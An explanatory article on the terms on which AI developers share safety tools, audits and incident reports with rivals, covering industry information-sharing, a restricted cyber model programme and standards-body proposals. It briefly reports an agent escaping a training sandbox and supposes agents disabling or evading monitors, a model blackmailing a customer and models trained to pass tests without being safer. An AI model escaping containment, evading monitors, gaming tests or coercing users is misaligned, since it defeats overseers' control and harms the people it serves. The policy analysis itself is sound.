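# Conditions on sharing safety tools and audits among AI developers

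## What AI developers share for safety, and on what terms

Companies that build advanced AI models also develop ways to check them, including software that tests a model before release, smaller models that monitor its output, and methods for finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Some companies are well ahead of others in this work. A leading company can give its safety work to competitors, exchange it for theirs, or supply it only to competitors that promise to behave in a certain way. People disagree about requiring such promises because they might spread good practice through the industry but might also let one company direct another.

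Suppose developer A has a monitor, a program that reads the logs of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, writing code and using websites) and flags dangerous behaviour, such as an agent disabling the checks on it. Developer B runs similar agents, has nothing as good, and asks for the monitor. A is then the supplier and B the recipient of safety tooling, which means any software, model or method for testing, monitoring or safeguarding an AI system. How much A can ask for in return depends mostly on B's outside option, which is what B can still do, and how well it fares, if it turns the offer down. A can ask for much more if B would otherwise run its agents unmonitored than if B could build a decent monitor in a month.

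### What changes hands

A might supply other things besides tooling. They differ in what they cost A and in whether A can take them back.

| Item | Cost to the supplier | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Engineers' time; rivals learn what the supplier tests for, and could train a model to pass without making it safer | The recipient keeps its copy |
| Safeguard model, such as a classifier that blocks harmful requests | Training; anyone who holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can look for ways past it at leisure | Downloaded weights stay with the recipient; access through the supplier's servers can end |
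| Audit: an examination of a developer's models or practices by someone outside the team responsible for them, against stated criteria | Skilled staff and computing time | The recipient keeps the report, which dates with each new model; the supplier can decline to do the next one |
| Research | The supplier's lead, since some safety findings also make models more capable | Nobody can recall a published method |
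| Incident reports | Embarrassment, legal exposure, clues to the supplier's weak points | The recipient cannot unlearn them; the supplier can stop sending more |

A condition has more force when A can withdraw what it shared. If B holds a copy, a licence still legally binds B, but A has to discover the breach and go to court, and the copy keeps working in the meantime. If B uses the monitor over the internet, on A's servers, A can switch it off, and A's government may be able to as well. According to the product history on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5, a model offered only to vetted partners, became unavailable in 2026 under US export controls. Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A recipient that builds its safety routine around a hosted tool therefore risks losing access to it.

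The main risk for a company that shares an incident report is how others may use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear that it will lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. It also advises against rules under which telling a rival about a near-miss triggers a legal duty to report it to the government, since companies would then tell their rivals less.

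### Five grades of condition

A can attach more or less to the monitor. From lightest to heaviest:

1. No condition. A publishes the monitor and B does as it likes with it.
2. A use limit. B may use the monitor to catch dangerous behaviour but not, say, to train a more capable agent.
3. A reciprocity condition. B must return the same kind of thing, such as a monitor of its own for A's monitor.
4. A narrow adoption condition. B must follow a standard of A's choosing, but the standard governs only the monitor: who may operate it, how B secures it, what records B keeps.
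5. A broad adoption condition. B must follow A's standard across its whole development: which tests come before a larger training run, when to hold back a release, whether to admit an embedded evaluator (a third-party assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside the company).

Arrangements often combine several of these conditions. The scale doesn't include price, because a supplier can charge for a tool and set no other conditions, or give it away under a contract that sets many.

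Several concerns about sharing have little to do with the grade. B may run its agents harder because the monitor makes each risky step less dangerous. This is called risk compensation, and it may happen whether B got the monitor free or on terms. Free-riding, or benefiting from others' safety work without contributing to it, is if anything a problem of the lighter grades. Exchanging sensitive information with rivals can raise competition law concerns even when no standard is involved.

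Adoption conditions, narrow or broad, raise a new problem because somebody has to interpret the standard, decide whether B has kept to it, and revise it. If A does this, B may find the terms changing after it has come to rely on the monitor. A's power over the terms would subject B to what political philosophers call domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at its own discretion, whether or not the power is used. This gives some reason to hand the standard to a standards body, an organisation that writes rules for many developers and may check compliance. The broad adoption condition is also harder to justify, because A has an obvious interest in how B handles A's monitor, but it is much less obvious why supplying a monitor should give A a say over B's release dates.

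### Tools that anyone may copy

Much safety tooling is free to download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes Inspect, a framework for testing language models, under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice on copies. In 2025, Anthropic used the same licence for Petri, in which one AI agent probes a model through many staged conversations and another model scores the transcripts. That year OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a policy the user writes, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Under that licence, a user who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses the patent licence that came with it. None of these terms requires a rival developer to do anything about safety, so a rival could run Petri on its models, get worrying results and release the models anyway.

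Meta distributes Llama Guard, a classifier that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, under the community licence for its Llama models, which includes a list of forbidden uses. The licence also requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. This requirement affects only a handful of developers, which are Meta's largest competitors.

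Open tools also affect the conditions suppliers can set on closed ones. A developer that rejects a supplier's terms can still download Inspect or Petri and test its models with them, so a supplier that wants to impose conditions has to offer something distinctly better.

### Information for members

Publishing a newly found weakness is riskier than publishing a testing framework, because attackers can use it. Developers share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose member companies in May 2026 were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the exchange as voluntary and limited to member firms. The agreement covers three kinds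 of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. The second is threats, meaning people who try to steal or tamper with models, and the methods those people use. The third is what the Forum calls capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act on its own.

The agreement limits how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards and safety research, and the wording of nearly every entry restricts it to safety or security. The list also allows a member to use what it learns to generate artificial data and fine-tune a model on it, provided the aim is to close a known safety gap. That limit is probably the hardest to enforce, since fine-tuning happens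 inside the recipient's company, and the Forum's published description doesn't mention anyone who checks compliance.

Reciprocity is expected more than required. The Forum describes information sharing as "typically bidirectional" and reciprocal, but it describes no minimum contribution and no penalty for a member that receives information without sharing any. The agreement as written therefore leaves room for free-riding, and relies on six companies that meet repeatedly to notice who contributes nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic made a more direct exchange in 2025, when each tested the other's models.

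According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress report from the Frontier Model Forum, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May it was crediting the agreement with concrete improvements at member firms. It gives no figures and describes no specific flaw that one member fixed because another reported it, so for now the only evidence for the claim is the Forum's own statement.

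If developers A and B were both members of the Forum, A could already use this channel to warn B about a way agents evade monitoring. A might later be able to share the monitor itself, because the Forum wants to use the channel to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. The Forum also wants to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers.

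### Access on loan: Project Glasswing

The most complete set of conditions in use applies to a hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Here an AI developer gave rivals access to a protective tool on terms, several of which are public. Strictly, the model was not safety tooling, since the partners used it to repair browsers and operating systems, not to check AI models.

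The recipients included rivals. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. These companies or their parents develop advanced models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, directly or through a subsidiary. OpenAI was not on the list. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said he would welcome OpenAI "in principle", according to DigitalToday, citing an interview with the media outlet Sources.

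Partners first had to agree to use the model only for defensive work. Anthropic stated in the accompanying technical report that partners received it for defensive cybersecurity only and that its ordinary usage policy still applied. Quartz reported that the restriction was contractual. Graham said that partners could not use Mythos for product development or for research and development. Anthropic could use the model for any purpose. Graham acknowledged the imbalance of power and called it standard practice for companies with their own research. The restriction has a safety rationale, because it limits a dangerous capability to defensive use, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each reason contributed to it.

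A mild condition also required partners to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", which left each partner to judge its own ability. In return, they got up to $100 million in usage credits between them and would pay a published price per unit of text once the credits ran out.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners had signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from passing on what the Mythos model found, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent cyber risk. Anthropic answered that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the outset, and it relaxed the rule in May. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners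 can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that partners could now tell other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, so long as they followed responsible disclosure, the custom of giving a software's maker time to fix a flaw before the details are made public. The original clause may have suited both Anthropic and its partners, but it exposed third parties who ran the same faulty software and had no say in the terms.

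The terms then moved up the scale. When the company added about 150 organisations in June, each had to meet its security requirements before getting access, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. In October it folded the project into a larger scheme with three levels of access, which it announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved existing Glasswing members to the most permissive level. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, are a narrow adoption condition in nearly pure form. At that level an organisation must attest that it has, among other things:

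- logins that resist phishing, and access keys that it replaces at least every seven days;
- devices under its own management, with malware protection and controls on outbound network traffic;
- background checks.

No more than 25 people may use the model, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. By default, Anthropic also retains data on what participants do to look for misuse, and requires that people be able to review activity flagged by its automated checks. This poses a risk to a rival developer that it doesn't pose to a hospital, because a rival that used the model to find vulnerabilities in its own code would leave a record of them with a competitor. Anthropic allows some exemptions from data retention and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

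All of these rules concern the borrowed model and the people with access to it. None of the reported terms governs how Google or Microsoft trains, tests or releases its own systems. Even so, the scheme already has the features that make adoption conditions contentious. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion", though only where it sees activity that it judges to break its policies. It also revises the standard for organisations that have already joined. From 15 December 2026 the lowest level of access, which now accepts keys with a seven-day life, will no longer accept such keys. The change looks sensible as security practice, but B would still have to comply or lose the tool.

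The supplier's power depends on what alternatives other companies have, and those improved quickly. By May, OpenAI had opened a programme called Daybreak, which let any company request a scan of its code by filling in a short form. In June, Anthropic itself predicted that many other developers would have models of the same class within six to twelve months. A lead of that length gives a supplier real leverage mainly over companies whose problems are too urgent to wait.

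### Promises about the whole of development

The broad adoption condition is the hardest to find in practice. Among these arrangements, the Frontier Model Forum's entry requirement comes closest. Google's 2023 announcement of the organisation, *Frontier Model Forum*, asked for a "strong commitment" to safety and a willingness to take part. The Forum's current rules, in *Membership*, are stricter. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them. It must also give evidence of safety reviews that continue throughout a model's life and may delay or suspend deployment, support outside evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

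Because the information-sharing agreement has so far covered only members, a developer that wants the jailbreak reports has had to accept duties that apply to its whole business. This resembles a broad adoption condition, but it is milder because the rules come from an association rather than a single supplier, and because they require guidelines and reviews without specifying what the guidelines must contain or how bad a result must be to stop a release. Developer B could join with a safety policy that Developer A considers weak. If the Forum goes ahead with its plan to share with non-members, access to the information will depend even less on a developer's general policy.

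None of these arrangements requires rivals to adopt a developer's general safety policy in order to receive its safety tools, though companies may have signed such contracts in private. Based on the public terms described here, the debate over broad adoption conditions is more about proposals than existing practice, so evidence about how such conditions work has to come from theory, experiments and other industries.

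The biggest developers are meanwhile cooperating more closely. OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The three companies are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

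## Trading safety tools for commitments, or giving them away

Developer A can trade its monitor for a promise from Developer B, or it can give the monitor away and hope that B uses it well. Each course has a prominent defender whose company also does something closer to the other. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed that access to the most capable models should depend on following common rules, and his company also gives safety classifiers away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that good practice spreads through publication and example, and his company sets strict terms for its Mythos models. Neither man was writing specifically about safety tools, so applying their arguments to A's monitor takes some care.

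*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of the leading American companies were coming to agree that AI development might soon have to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI later said that in September it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. A developer with better safety tools than its rivals could try to achieve a little of this by itself, by supplying the tools only to rivals that agree to be careful.

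### When a condition changes behaviour

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gives the standard account of why careful companies need careful rivals. The three researchers argue that markets, liability law and regulation push AI companies towards safety more weakly than they push companies in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm from an unsafe one falls on people who never bought it. If coming first pays well, a company is tempted to cut safety work to gain speed. Its rivals then cut theirs to keep up, and they all finish in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, with more dangerous systems. The researchers admit that coming first may not pay so well in AI, which would weaken the temptation.

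They reduce the problem to two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. Let *a* be what a company gets if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. Let *p* be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other will be careful. Then being careful makes sense if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

This is more likely to hold when a company trusts the other more (higher *p*), gains more when both are careful (higher *a*), loses less from being careful alone (higher *b*), gains less from exploiting a careful rival (lower *c*), and does worse when nobody is careful (lower *d*).

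The same inequality can show when a condition on a safety tool would change B's choice. The numbers below are invented and stand for how well B does.

| | Both careful | Only B careful | Only B careless | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Tool worth 3 to any user, free to all | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Same tool, supplied only to careful developers | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Tool that helps only careful developers, free to all | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

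With no tool, B does better by 2 if it is careless, whatever its rival does. A free tool worth 3 to any user raises every payoff by 3, so B is better off but has as much reason to cut corners as before. If A supplies the tool only to careful developers, B does better by 1 if it is careful. The main argument for conditions is that a gift B keeps however it behaves gives it no added reason to behave well. But the tool has to be worth more to B than cutting corners is. A tool worth 1 would not make B careful, and the more B gives up by following A's standard, the more valuable A's tool has to be.

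The reply, in the last row, is that some tools are useful only to a developer that is trying to be careful. A testing framework is nearly worthless to a company that doesn't intend to test, but it makes testing cheaper for one that is undecided, so it can change B's choice without a contract. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the same research, makes the general point that developers are less tempted to skip precautions when they are cheaper and easier. A monitor is a harder case because risk compensation could make even a careless B want one, and a condition might then do some good.

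The condition works only if A can tell careful developers from careless ones. Askell and colleagues warn that companies can be careful to different degrees and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. If A can't tell, a careless B gets the tool by promising to be careful, and has the same incentives as if A had given the tool to everyone.

### Access as a lever

A private developer has few ways to influence a careless rival. It can criticise the rival, lobby for new laws, compete for staff, and decide what to supply, but it can't inspect the rival's computers or block a release. Defenders of conditions think that supplying something valuable without asking for anything in return wastes a chance to influence the rival.

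Altman's proposal would use this kind of influence on a very large scale. In the Financial Times in July 2026, two weeks after a G7 summit, he called for a US-led international forum that would set safety standards and publish impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. The forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (Altman, 2026), the Arabic translation published by the newspaper Al Bayan, gives more detail on how this would work. Countries would join by committing to the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and accreditation, and in return could count on access to advanced systems. Altman thinks the forum could also govern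 the AI developers themselves and shield them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He warns that without worldwide standards, the only option left will be strict limits on AI, which countries may impose one by one.

The word "leverage" comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares Altman's proposal with those of Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Altman himself dwells more on spreading the benefits of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI took the same line at the summit, telling reporters that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Some governments had reason to want that assurance, because the US restrictions on Mythos 5 were new. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), an AFP report,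 describes fears that the United States would keep tight control of the technology. A government would see Altman's plan as a guarantee of access if it was happy with the forum's rules, and as a threat to cut it off if it objected to them.

The plan would work better on customers than on rivals. A bank or a ministry that needs frontier models would have a strong reason to seek accreditation, but a careless developer with its own frontier model could do without anyone else's. The forum could reach that developer by closing markets to it. OpenAI's 2019 summary gives the example of lead-free solder, which electronics makers had to adopt to sell in the European Union, so a maker that switched had little to fear from one that didn't. But governments control entry to markets, so a developer acting alone can't make that threat. In this respect, A's monitor may give it more influence over B than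 its best model would, since B already has a model but lacks a monitor.

Enforcement is also difficult. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train frontier models. An accredited company could be racing ahead in secret. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* therefore urges governments to accept the industry's offer only with substantial changes, which could include audits of companies' conduct. In September, OpenAI again called for American leadership in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and added a call for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, which would at least give inspectors something to compare.

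Altman argues that citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules, and that a handful of companies in San Francisco shouldn't make the decisive choices about how people use AI. His article therefore supports making access conditional, but gives little support to a supplier setting the terms for its own competitors.

### Free-riders, cover and delay

Besides changing B's choice, conditions can keep A's safety work from putting it at a disadvantage. Suppose A puts fifty engineers to work on its monitor while B puts fifty on making models more capable. If A gives the monitor away, B has both the monitor and the better models. Over several rounds A may stop doing safety work, or lose its lead and whatever influence it had. A reciprocity condition would make B put some of its own engineers on safety.

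Supporters of free sharing can answer that B's copy takes nothing away from A's. If A would have built the monitor for its own agents anyway, it loses very little when B free-rides, and it benefits from B's agents being monitored too. Free-riding does real damage when the work is expensive and never finished, as with audits that someone has to repeat for each new model. So the free-riding argument supports asking for something in return for audits more than for copies of software.

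Conditions can also stop B from using the monitor to make itself look safer than it is. B might tell customers and regulators that it runs the best monitor in the industry while its staff ignore most of what the monitor flags. In a similar imaginary case from OpenAI's 2019 summary, a company racing to sell software for drones and other robots includes a popular feature that explains the software's decisions. The company knows that the explanations are misleading and serve mainly to reassure people, but regulators miss the problem until there is a catastrophe. A can guard against this with a narrow condition, such as requiring B to act on serious warnings within a set time and keep a record, or barring B from mentioning the monitor in its advertising.

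The most serious objection to conditions is that people stay unprotected while A and B negotiate, and for much longer if B refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor would halve the risk from B's agents, that A's standard would remove a further fifth of the original risk, and that both would matter for two years. If A gives the monitor away at once, the monitor removes half the risk for 24 months, which is equivalent to removing all of it for 12 months. If A insists on the standard and B accepts after four months of negotiations, the monitor and the standard together remove 70 per cent of the risk for 20 months, which is equivalent to removing all of it for 14 months. If B refuses, the risk stays the same. On these figures, A should insist only if it thinks the probability that B will accept is at least six-sevenths. If negotiations took seven months, A would do better to give the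 monitor away even if B were certain to accept.

A can avoid some of this by lending B a hosted monitor during the negotiations, or by giving away the current version and attaching terms to the next. But to carry out its threat, A would have to switch off a monitor that is protecting people, and the threat is much weaker if B doubts that A would do so. A would probably do best to attach conditions only to tools that B can do without for a few months, and to share urgent warnings, such as a newly found way for agents to evade monitoring, without conditions.

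### OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made one of the earliest conditional offers of help between AI developers, and it offered much more than a tool. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The terms would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the offer because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

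OpenAI's offer didn't require the other project to sign anything, but the project already had to be the kind of organisation OpenAI trusted. In principle, this gives every developer a reason to be visibly careful in advance, and it avoids the problem of a supplier that keeps rewriting its terms. Askell and colleagues cite the clause as an example of a step that companies might take against a harmful race. But OpenAI set no test for being value-aligned and named no one else to judge. It would have to decide whether a competitor deserved its help when it had the most to lose by agreeing, since it would be giving up its own attempt to build AGI.

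The Charter also commits OpenAI, with no such condition, to driving the broad adoption of safety research across the AI community. OpenAI expected to publish less of its work over time for safety and security reasons, but expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* later called on the leading developers to agree on shared safety principles and to share their safety research.

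It is unclear whether OpenAI is still committed to the assistance clause. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by five core principles, the first being democratisation. Yet the Charter was still on its website that month with the clause intact. A rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help. Recipients of more modest offers face the same uncertainty, because a developer that changes itself to qualify for help takes on the burden immediately, and the supplier may have lost interest by the time the help is due.

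### Publishing and leading by example

The argument for giving safety work away is that one developer's accident can harm the others. If B's agents cause a disaster, the public may not distinguish them from A's, and A could face the same loss of trust and hurried legislation. In 2019, OpenAI listed such shared losses among the factors that make cooperation easier. A therefore benefits from making B safer even if B gives nothing in return. Once A has built and tested its monitor, sharing a copy takes almost no extra money or work, though it carries the disclosure risks already mentioned.

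*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of how good practice could spread without anyone demanding it. Amodei calls this process the "Race to the Top". Once someone publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract the best staff, which pushes other companies to match them. Amodei says he doesn't mean by this a rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

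As evidence, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice X. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen customers or the press have the same effect. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they are mostly implicit and nobody directs them.

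This still puts pressure on B, since B loses people it wanted to hire. But B doesn't come to depend on anything A could take away, and nobody at A has to decide whether B has complied.

Amodei's story is plausible, and he would know what his recruits told him, but it is weak evidence. He names no practice or rival, gives no dates, and describes only growing interest, which can fall well short of adoption. A rival might have become interested in the practice because of an accident, a new law or its own researchers. Amodei is also judging his own strategy, which he writes is supported by Anthropic's record. A proper test would need to establish when each company adopted a practice, and compare companies that had lost recruits over it with companies that hadn't.

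The spread of embedded evaluators comes closer to testing the Race to the Top. Earlier in the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit them, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for anyone else. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This order of events fits the Race to the Top. But a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry, as Amodei mentions, and OpenAI had to answer for the escaped agent. Either could have persuaded OpenAI, and there is no sign yet that recruits influenced the decision.

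Recruits can influence only the companies that want to hire them. They would have little effect on a developer in another country, or on one whose staff care mostly about speed. Candidates also respond to practices they can see from outside. They may know whether a company admits evaluators, but are less likely to know whether anyone reads the monitor's warnings overnight.

On this view, if B copies a practice that A pioneered, the Race to the Top is working, and A has already benefited from the people the practice helped it hire. This is a good answer to free-riding as long as A stands out. Once every developer hosts embedded evaluators, nobody will join A because of them, but A will still have to pay for them. A then needs a new practice to be known for, or another reason to keep the old one.

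Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, and that a company that stays in front speeds up the whole field. Attaching conditions to safety tools has the same problem because it also depends on being ahead, though a company can lead in safety tools without leading in models. Amodei doesn't think that setting an example is enough. In the same essay, he proposes legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit the pace of development. Such a law would also impose conditions on developers, but they would apply to every company it covered, and no supplier could bargain over them.

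### Do developers hoard safety research?

Some AI safety researchers suspect that companies leave safety work unpublished for commercial reasons. If only one company knew how to make its models reliable, it could use that reliability to attract customers. It might also withhold findings that would embarrass it or attract regulators. If a law later required a level of safety that only its methods could reach, its rivals would have to stop selling their models until they caught up. While the methods stayed unpublished, other teams would waste time and computing power rediscovering them, and competitors would keep building stronger models without them.

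There is little evidence that AI developers hoard safety research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that its researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. But strategic papers aren't necessarily safety papers. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work went unpublished, but that doesn't show why. The remaining evidence is mainly private remarks from current and former employees. Some people who have worked at OpenAI describe growing obstacles to publication, while researchers at Anthropic describe a good deal of freedom, limited by the time it takes to write things up. A lack of time could explain many unpublished results without any hoarding, especially if most of them are minor. Outsiders can't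 see these results, so they can't easily tell whether that is the reason.

Companies also have a motive to share safety work even while they keep their other work secret. If one company's model fails at a task, the customer may switch to a competitor's, but if the model tries to blackmail the customer, the customer may give up on AI models altogether, which hurts the competitor too. This motive is strongest for rare and frightening failures. Customers can easily compare models on everyday failures, such as refusing harmless requests, so a company that has fixed these gains something by keeping the fix to itself. Customers have much less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of catastrophe, because each of them would bear only a tiny share of the harm. A company therefore gains little by keeping secret a method that only prevents catastrophes, but many methods also fix everyday failures.

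If hoarding were common, supporters of free sharing could no longer assume that companies lose little by publishing. Conditions would then have a use that their defenders seldom mention, because a company might release a method it would otherwise keep secret if it got something in return. If hoarding were rare, conditions would mostly require something in return for work that companies already give away.

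### What divides the two views

Much of the disagreement is about facts that differ from one tool to the next. These include whether B wants the tool enough to change its conduct for it, whether a careless B would find it useful, whether A could tell if B broke its word, how long B would go unprotected during negotiations, and how much safety work A would stop doing if rivals could have it for nothing. Companies may differ too, since some may want to be careful but lack the means, while others have the means but lack the motive. Someone who thinks most developers are of the first kind will want to publish nearly everything, while someone who thinks most are of the second kind will want to hold something back.

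Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose A's condition would lower the total risk on average, because most developers would accept it, but B will refuse. The people whom B's agents might then harm had no part in the negotiations, and A could have protected them while giving up almost nothing. One view is that A may not bargain with their safety. The other is that B put them at risk by refusing, and that a supplier who always gives in can never protect anyone by asking for more in return.

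People similarly disagree about A's responsibility if it supplies a reckless B. A might have prevented some accidents, but it might also have given B the confidence to attempt something it would otherwise have put off. They also disagree about whether it is unfair for B to benefit from work it declined to share in, and whether fairness between companies matters much when the public bears most of the risk. Even someone who thinks A's standard is excellent can question A's right to set it for a competitor.

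## Leaving the conditions to a shared or public standards body

Developer A could refuse to hand over its monitor until B meets a standard written by someone else. People who favour this accept much of the case for conditions, but they object to a company acting as supplier, rule-maker and judge towards its own competitor. They disagree about whether the rules should instead come from an association of developers, a private body under government supervision, or a government agency.

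### Splitting supply from rule-making

Suppose a standards body, C, writes rules for monitoring AI agents. A developer has to log what its agents do, have a person look at any serious warning within an hour, and shut down any agent that tampers with its monitor. An assessor independent of both A and B checks whether B follows these rules, and C issues a certificate if it does. A's contract with B then needs only one safety clause, which requires A to supply the monitor while B's certificate is valid.

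When C sets the conditions, A can't tighten them just because B has started winning its customers, or quietly excuse a company it likes. If A needs a certificate too, it has to meet every demand it persuades C to adopt, which should keep the demands reasonable. B needs only one certificate for all the suppliers that accept it, and if A thinks B reviewed its warnings too slowly, C decides.

A could easily regain its power, though. If it may turn away a developer that holds a certificate, it still decides who gets the monitor. To prevent this, A would have to commit to supplying every certified developer on published terms and, if it hosts the monitor, to keeping the service running while B appeals. A's influence over C is harder to rule out. A probably employs many of the people who understand monitors best, and C may adopt A's internal rules because nobody else has written any.

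### Votes, fees and penalties

The usual model in this debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

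An AI equivalent would have to decide how its members vote. It might have nine members, three of them much larger than the rest, and require a two-thirds majority to pass a standard. With one vote each, the three large companies would need three allies to pass a standard and one to block it. If votes were proportional to fees and the three paid 70 per cent of the budget, they could pass any standard, even if the other six objected. Seats for people from outside the industry would help, since the public bears most of the risk, but those people would need their own technical staff to avoid relying on the companies' explanations.

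Large companies can also gain influence through funding, even without votes. A body that depends on three donors will hesitate to fail one of them. A compulsory fee set by a fixed formula is safer than a donation, because a company can't threaten to withhold it after a bad result. Appeals need similar care. If B loses its certificate, a panel of its competitors would have an interest in upholding the decision. Even a fair panel may be of little use if it takes six months to decide while B's agents run unmonitored.

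The hardest choice concerns developers that stay out. A brokerage outside FINRA loses most of its business, but a developer outside C would lose only A's monitor and anything else that members share, and could still release models. That loss may be severe for a small company that can't build its own monitor and barely matter to a large, reckless one. As with Altman's proposed forum, only a government could put more pressure on developers to join, for example by requiring membership of any company that sells to public agencies or releases a model.

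### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published an essay on 14 July 2026 proposing a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA. Developers would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power for its tests. Its role would go well beyond deciding who may use a monitor, since it could coordinate a slowdown if the tests revealed major risks, as reported in Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

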